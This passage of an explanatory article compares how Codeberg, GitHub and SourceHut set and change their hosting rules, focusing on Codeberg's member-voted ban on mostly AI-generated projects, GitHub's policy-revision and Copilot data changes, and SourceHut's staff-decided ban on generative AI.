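The Presidium locked the cryptocurrency discussion in the same message that referred to defnull's comment. It cited apparent brigading, an organised rush of people from other sites. After the lock, only contributors could comment. A user who was not a member had suggested locking it once the link reached Hacker News, to avoid a pointless fight. Another replied sarcastically that the elites had spoken and the plebeians must not debate.

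The discussion had become repetitive and sometimes abusive, and volunteers had little to gain from moderating it. But some people were trying to find out whether they had to move. Codeberg closed the discussion of the AI clause too and sent people to a chat room, where an answer helps whoever is present and then scrolls out of view. A page of questions and answers would have saved the moderators from repeating themselves and given developers something to refer to later.

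Project owners who aren't members could also, at least in principle, ask about a project they were unsure of at the weekly online meetings Codeberg introduced in late 2025. The meetings are held on Tuesday evenings and are open to everyone, though Codeberg expects mostly members to attend. Anyone can raise a matter in the first few minutes, but a spoken answer from whoever attends would not bind the moderators.

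### How members can reverse the ban

When the Presidium locked the discussion, it invited any member unhappy with the change to propose reversing it at the next assembly. Members can propose reversing the AI clause in the same way. A user must first join the association, and needs active membership to vote on the motion.

The motion should contain the exact text to delete or replace, preferably as a pull request against the Terms of Use. If it arrives before the invitation is sent, it goes out with the invitation, and the other members have six weeks to consider it, rather than the two or less they get with a late motion. Submitting it early also leaves time to improve the wording in public before the text is final.

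Repeal needs a simple majority, and a tie would leave the ban in place. If the same 502 people voted on repeal, it would need 252 votes, so 108 supporters of the ban would have to change their minds. If nobody did, opponents would need 215 more voters. That many new active members would together pay at least €5,160 a year in dues at the standard rate.

A narrower amendment would have a better chance of passing. Members could keep the ban but write the most useful guidelines into it, with exceptions for small projects and for those with a long history before LLMs. People who voted yes to stop the video player might be willing to protect the receipt script. Members could also add a notice period and an appeal without giving up anything the ban's supporters care about.

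Members who object more to how the rule is applied than to the rule itself can vote accordingly in the next Presidium election. The assembly will probably hold it in 2027, when the current Presidium's term ends, and the new Presidium will oversee how the moderators apply the clause.

None of this suspends the ban. Unless a hundred members force an earlier assembly, the clause will apply for about a year before anyone can vote on it again. A repeal in summer 2027 would do little for a developer who has to move in autumn 2026, and who then has less reason than before to pay dues to the association that could pass it.

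## How GitHub and SourceHut change their rules

GitHub's users can't vote on its rules or force a new decision, because GitHub is a company owned by Microsoft. At SourceHut, a much smaller forge, the staff make these decisions. Both still consult people outside the company before some changes, and in 2021 GitHub rewrote a rule twice because of the responses.

### GitHub's right to amend its terms

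GitHub may amend its Terms of Service at any time "at our sole discretion". The current version took effect on 27 April 2026. The company promises at least 30 days' notice of material changes, such as a price increase, on its website or by email. Anyone who keeps using the site after the notice period agrees to the new terms. For smaller changes, continued use counts as agreement immediately.

A ban like Codeberg's would surely be a material change, since some users would have to leave. But the promise of notice gives projects limited protection, because GitHub may also end anyone's access "with or without cause, with or without notice". It could therefore remove a project without changing its terms. It may also transfer the agreement, including the licence users have given it to use their content, to another company without asking them.

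GitHub has changed its terms less often than these clauses allow. ConductAtlas's comparison of versions shows that the previous terms dated from 16 November 2020, so they stood for almost five and a half years. During that time GitHub revised some of its other policies, which users also have to follow.

### What outsiders can do

GitHub keeps its policies in a public repository, where anyone can see each change and copy the text for their own site. According to *Updates to our Terms of Service and Privacy Statement now merged* (2020), GitHub opens a pull request 24 hours before most changes take effect. It posts material changes to the main policies 30 days ahead so that people can comment.

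GitHub, like Codeberg, drafts its rules as pull requests, but GitHub's employees decide what to merge. Outsiders can raise a problem or suggest wording without joining or paying anything. According to the contributor guide in GitHub's *site policy*, the company is unlikely to merge their text directly unless it corrects a typo. If GitHub likes an idea, it may rework the idea internally and then open its own pull request.

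In the 2020 comment round, people asked how much GitHub scans uploads automatically and how its rules applied to satirical art. GitHub answered them and reworded passages that had caused confusion. The edits it listed made the policies clearer without changing much of their substance.

Users have stronger rights when GitHub acts against their own projects. GitHub's appeals procedure gives them six months to dispute a decision and requires a person to decide the appeal. If the reviewer also made the original decision and still agrees with it, a different employee must review the case. Some users in the European Union can then take the dispute to an out-of-court body under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Users who accept that they broke a rule can instead fix the problem and ask for reinstatement.

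When a rule uses a word like "mostly", an appeal would be useful because a developer could argue that a moderator had misjudged how much of the code an LLM wrote. It couldn't remove the rule. Codeberg announced no appeal procedure with its ban.

GitHub also publishes figures on its moderation. Its *Developer policy update* announced data for all of 2025, with clearer charts of restrictions for abuse, appeals and reinstatements. Copyright complaints account for many of the removals. GitHub's *Transparency Center* lists 31,151 projects taken down in 2024, and TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* gives 47,228 for 2025, an increase of about 52%. Outsiders can use these totals to notice a sudden rise in removals, but not to tell whether GitHub judged each case well.

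### GitHub's rules on AI-generated projects

GitHub has no rule against projects that consist mostly of AI-generated code, and its Acceptable Use Policies don't mention who or what wrote a program. The company has a commercial reason to welcome such projects because it sells Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Bada (2026), in *L'anti-GitHub européen dit non au code écrit par Claude et Codex*, contrasted Codeberg's vote with GitHub's efforts to add Copilot throughout its site.

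GitHub limits the load that projects put on its machines. Users may not place an "undue burden" on its servers through automated means. The company can slow down or suspend accounts that use far more bandwidth than others with similar features, and it can delete repositories that strain its infrastructure after giving advance notice. GitHub's terms for additional products apply the same idea to Actions, its CI/CD service. The burden of a job must not be out of proportion to its benefit for users, so a job with little benefit may still be acceptable if it also uses little capacity.

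This is close to the rule on resource use that some of Codeberg's critics wanted. The invented video player, whose nightly releases nobody downloads, could well break it, and so could a handwritten project that wasted as much. The receipt script would not break it. GitHub also charges for some usage above a free allowance, so it can host heavy users whom Codeberg would have to subsidise.

GitHub makes its users responsible for the risks of generated code. People who use its AI features must review and test the output, and check whether any of it requires a licence from someone else. Codeberg gave unclear copyright and harmful code as its reasons for the ban. GitHub acknowledges both risks in its terms but still hosts the code.

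### The 2021 rules on exploits

An exploit is code that uses a security flaw to break into a system. Researchers publish exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to help others defend against it, but attackers can use the same code. In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's exploit for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. The removal drew criticism, and GitHub then revised its policy. The Hacker News (2021) described the revision as a direct result of the criticism.

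GitHub's chief security officer, Mike Hanley, opened the discussion on 29 April. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Hanley (2021) invited anyone interested to comment until 1 June. The draft was pull request 397, which vollmera (2021) opened for the company.

The existing rule banned "any active malware or exploits". Read literally, it covered many tools security teams use to test their own systems. GitHub's draft referred instead to malware or exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Hanley wanted to narrow the rule, but many readers thought the new wording gave GitHub more power.

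Their best example was mimikatz, a program that exposes weaknesses in how Windows handles passwords. Defenders learn from it, but attackers also use it every day. Since attacks with it are always going on, GitHub could have used the draft to remove it at any time. Other commenters asked who would decide what counted as harm, and several suspected that Microsoft wanted to keep embarrassing exploits off the site. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates* reported the discontent while the comment round was still open.

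Hanley conceded within about a day that the draft had not made things clearer. GitHub published revisions on 3 May and 20 May. The final version addressed several of the main objections, as GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) and the pull request discussion show.

| Objection to the first draft | GitHub's response |
|---|---|
| It could cover research tools that attackers also use | Explicitly allowed such "dual-use" tools and assumed good intentions |
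| Nobody could tell what "harm" meant | Limited it to technical harms such as downtime, data loss and physical damage |
| Researchers needed a way to contest a removal | Wrote its existing appeals process into the policy |
| A security contact could expose people who publish anonymously | Made clear that giving a contact was optional |

GitHub accepted only some of its critics' requests. The security company Tenable urged it to drop any wording that would let it censor dual-use code, but GitHub kept the power to restrict such code in rare cases of widespread abuse, preferably by putting it behind a login instead of deleting it.

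An employee merged the text on 4 June, 36 days after the draft appeared. One of the harshest early critics, who had told GitHub to listen to its users at least as much as to its lawyers, now thought the changes had "somewhat extinguished a fire". GitHub's current page on malware still allows dual-use research and uses the same list of technical harms.

People without a vote rewrote much of a GitHub rule, while Codeberg's members could vote on the AI clause in 2026 but couldn't change its wording. If Codeberg had run a similar round of feedback in May, someone would almost certainly have asked what "mostly" meant, and members could have voted on a better text.

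The critics had an unusually strong position. They were experts, many of them used GitHub for their work, and some threatened to leave. Hanley also wanted them to stay and maintained that he had never meant to change the policy, so the company gave up little by changing the wording. A commenter called KOLANICH pointed out another weakness: GitHub could already block any user for any reason. The new rule made clearer what researchers could expect, but GitHub kept that power.

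GitHub used the same method in April 2024 for a rule more closely related to AI, a proposed policy on tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub gave everyone until 20 May to comment and again promised to distinguish harmful misuse from legitimate dual use.

### The 2026 change on Copilot data

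On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that it would train AI models on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. It would begin collecting the data 30 days later, on 24 April.

The change covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. GitHub may collect what a user asks Copilot, the code around the cursor, file names, and the suggestions the user accepts or edits. It does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning stored code that Copilot never reads. But if a developer asks Copilot to repair a function in a private repository, that function may end up in the training data.

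Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, gave the reasons in a separate announcement. He said programmers accepted suggestions more often in several languages when the models had been trained partly on Microsoft employees' interactions, but he gave no figures. He expected data from a wider range of people to help further, and called the approach consistent with "established industry practices".

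People could respond in a discussion linked to the announcement. Tenki, which sells a code-review tool and so stands to gain from GitHub's troubles, counted 275 thumbs-down reactions and 12 upvotes there. Angry users are more likely to react than contented ones, so the counts don't measure what most Copilot users think. One of the main complaints was that GitHub should have asked people to opt in, but GitHub had already made the decision, and the terms that took effect in April kept the opt-out.

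The 30 days therefore gave users time to change a setting or leave, but apparently no influence over the rule. In 2020 GitHub had described the 30-day period as a chance to comment, but in March 2026 it invited questions, a much weaker offer.

The opt-out covers only what people type into AI features and what they get back. Under a different part of the terms, users license GitHub and Microsoft to train AI on the content they upload, and the opt-out does not apply to that licence. The code in a developer's public repositories therefore remains licensed for AI training even if they turn off the setting. Codeberg's promise not to train AI covers this kind of code.

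Business and Enterprise customers were exempt because separate agreements govern their data. GitHub therefore protects paying organisations better than individuals, whereas Codeberg doesn't let organisations vote.

### SourceHut's decision

SourceHut announced its restrictions on 27 August 2026, about five weeks after Codeberg's vote. It had been considering the question for some time and had raised it with its community in a discussion thread the week before. SourceHut reported strong support for restrictions but linked to the thread so that people could read both sides. It said that "ultimately this decision was made by staff", and it did not hold a vote.

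That candour makes the result easier to interpret, because the decision didn't depend on whether the people who posted in the thread represented SourceHut's users. But the staff described the community's mood in their own words, without a count, and users who disagreed had no formal way to block the decision.

SourceHut was equally open about its reasons. It complained that complicated CI/CD set-ups, large codebases and frequent changes waste its machines' time and can cause outages, often for projects that their developers soon abandon. But it said its reasons were mainly about "politics and ethics". It argued that AI companies take free software without respecting its licences and then charge rent for tools built from it. It cited chardet, a free software library that someone had rewritten with an LLM in a way that avoided its copyleft conditions.

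SourceHut also admitted that LLMs find real bugs, including security flaws, and that many programmers get good results from them. Its greatest concern was the climate. It compared the electricity needs of planned AI facilities to India's consumption, and it objected to working conditions, surveillance and harm to chatbot users.

The staff had explained that they don't turn all their political views into policy. They would not make a rule about Palestine, for example, because they lacked the knowledge to make a useful one. They argued that AI was different because they are experts on software and open source. This argument is stronger for the complaints about licences and server load than for the climate, which they called the biggest concern and on which a code host has no special expertise. They could reasonably reply that everyone has to cut emissions in their own line of work, but that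 reasoning would apply to many other subjects too.

### SourceHut's clause

The new terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs and other generative AI. This is far stricter than Codeberg's clause, because a single generated function breaks the rule, as does an email or bug report written with an LLM's help.

The words "which facilitates" also cover handwritten programs that Codeberg's clause allows, such as a tool for running an LLM on a laptop.

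The word "original" is meant to protect copies of other people's projects. The Linux kernel accepts some AI-assisted code, so SourceHut would not be a suitable main host for it. But a kernel developer can keep a personal copy on SourceHut and prepare changes there, as long as their own work follows the rule. SourceHut discourages but doesn't forbid asking an LLM questions or having it check code for security problems, provided people write the code themselves.

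### Notice and help for projects that have to leave

SourceHut gave its usual two weeks' notice, and the rule took effect for new projects on 10 September. Existing projects that had used AI could stay if they stopped using it for new work. SourceHut promised not to punish anyone for past AI use, and to act against users who harassed people for it.

The hypothetical photo catalogue could therefore stay on SourceHut if its two maintainers went back to writing code by hand, whereas Codeberg would probably let them keep using the LLM. SourceHut is stricter about future work but gives people a clearer assurance about work they have already done.

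Projects that want to keep using AI have to move. SourceHut set no deadline but asked them to have a workable plan as soon as possible, and it offered help or more time. Its export tool, hut, can transfer a project almost completely to another site that runs SourceHut's software, which anyone can install for free. Other forges can import part of the data. The announcement also recommended Forgejo, the software Codeberg runs on, and mentioned GitHub as an option for people who like AI tools.

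SourceHut won't scan code or otherwise look for undisclosed AI use. It will trust what users tell it, as it already does when they ask for free service because they can't afford to pay, and it won't ask for evidence in either case. Anyone it catches lying will lose their account. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule that nobody can check reliably, but like Codeberg's approach, it lets careful liars stay while honest developers leave.

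### The three procedures compared

The table uses the AI clause for Codeberg and SourceHut. For GitHub it gives the general procedure, because GitHub has no comparable clause.

| | Codeberg | GitHub | SourceHut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Voting members, by simple majority | The company | Staff |
| Who may propose a change | Members, including those who can't vote | Anyone may suggest one, but the company writes nearly all of the text | Staff, who invited users' views |
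| Notice to users | None beyond the public draft; in force about a day after the ballot | 30 days for material changes, usually 24 hours for others | Two weeks |
| Public debate | Comments on the draft, with other discussion in a members-only forum | Comment rounds on some rules; questions after the decision on Copilot data | A thread lasting about a week |
| Published reasons | Short ones with the clause, longer ones after the vote | Blog posts when it announces a change | A long statement two weeks before the rule took effect |
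| Appeal against a removal | None announced | Six months to appeal, with a second reviewer if needed | No formal appeal announced, but exceptions are possible |
| Reversal of the rule | Members, at the next assembly or one that 100 members demand | The company, at any time | Staff, at any time |

Codeberg took about as long as GitHub and SourceHut to turn a draft into a rule. Its clause was in the terms 24 days after it was made public. SourceHut took about three weeks from the start of its discussion, and GitHub took 30 days for the Copilot change. GitHub and SourceHut publicly announced their changes in advance and gave a date, but most Codeberg users heard nothing until the process was over.

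### Ronacher's case for a neutral host

Armin Ronacher published his criticism two days after Codeberg's ballot closed. He dislikes much about GitHub and wants it to face real competition, preferably from associations like Codeberg. But he values predictability and neutrality in a host more than democracy, and thinks a company can be more predictable and neutral than a democratic host without a clear constitution.

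The record mostly supports him on predictability. In June 2026, someone with a mostly AI-generated project on GitHub could be fairly confident that it would still be welcome in August, while someone with the same project on Codeberg found out in July that it wasn't. Codeberg was open about its politics, so its dislike of LLMs should have surprised few people, but nobody could have predicted when it would adopt a ban or that the ban would apply to "mostly" AI-generated projects.

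SourceHut's staff set a much harsher rule without a vote, but they gave users two weeks' notice, exempted past work and told users clearly what they could do next. Ronacher would have preferred either a harsher rule than Codeberg's or rules aimed directly at spam and heavy use. He can't work out what percentage of his recent projects an LLM wrote, and under SourceHut's rule he wouldn't need to. A host whose members vote on its rules can offer the same notice and exemption. Codeberg handled this change badly by not doing so, and its members could fix this by adding a transition period for any new ban to their bylaws.

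GitHub's terms set out users' rights, but the company can rewrite them whenever it likes. Codeberg's bylaws are harder to change. They don't guarantee a project's place on the site, but they give users more protection against a takeover.

GitHub's tolerance of AI-generated projects depends on its business. Microsoft makes money when people write code with Copilot, so developers who use AI can expect GitHub to keep hosting their projects. That incentive is a good basis for a forecast, perhaps better than a written promise. But it doesn't help developers whose interests differ from the company's, such as those who want to keep their code out of AI training. In March 2026, GitHub changed the rules on their data and gave them 30 days to opt out.

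GitHub isn't fully neutral, either. In 2021 it removed an exploit for its owner's product, and whatever its reasons, this gave researchers cause to doubt that it would treat every company's flaws alike. It must also enforce US sanctions, which prevent some people from using it. Codeberg's founders wanted an alternative to US platforms partly for this kind of reason. GitHub is more neutral than Codeberg about how people write code, which is what matters most to Ronacher, but less neutral about who may use the site and who may profit from what they upload.

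### Changing the rule from inside

Codeberg's best answer to Ronacher is that the people who lost can try again. The 275 people who gave GitHub's post a thumbs-down had no power over the policy. At Codeberg, 275 new active members could repeal the AI clause if everyone else voted as before. At GitHub and SourceHut, users can't force a reversal, however many object, although either might change its rules if enough customers left.

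Members' power to correct a mistake by vote is worth less to someone who just wants a place to keep a program, and frequent reversals would make the host less predictable. If members banned AI-generated projects in 2026, allowed them in 2027 and banned them again in 2028, the site would be a poor place to host a long-running project even if each vote were fair. Because this power conflicts with users' need for stable rules, a transition period would help more than a quicker vote.

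### Moving to another host

A developer who disagrees with any of the three hosts can leave. Moving is easier from Codeberg or SourceHut than from GitHub, because another site can run the same free software. GitHub promises to make a reasonable effort to give account owners a copy of their content if they ask within 90 days of leaving or losing their account, but they have to host it on different software.

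Running a server takes time and money, and the new owner has to deal with updates, backups and the same AI crawlers that trouble Codeberg. Owning the server doesn't make a project fully independent either. Codeberg owned its machines and still went offline in November when a domain company suspended its name. Maganti argued after the vote that a community is much harder to host than a Git repository. A project that moves can lose contributors who don't want another account or never find the new address.

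The main reason to ask more neutrality of GitHub than of Codeberg is that a project GitHub excluded would lose access to the largest pool of contributors anywhere. GitHub holds hundreds of millions of repositories, while Codeberg has about 300,000 and was founded for a particular purpose. A project Codeberg turns away loses a pleasant host and some goodwill, but can still find nearly all of its potential users elsewhere. Ronacher accepts that Codeberg may choose what it hosts. His complaint is stronger when applied to Codeberg's hope of becoming the place where free-software developers go when they leave GitHub, because many of them now use AI for some of their work and can't be sure they would be welcome.
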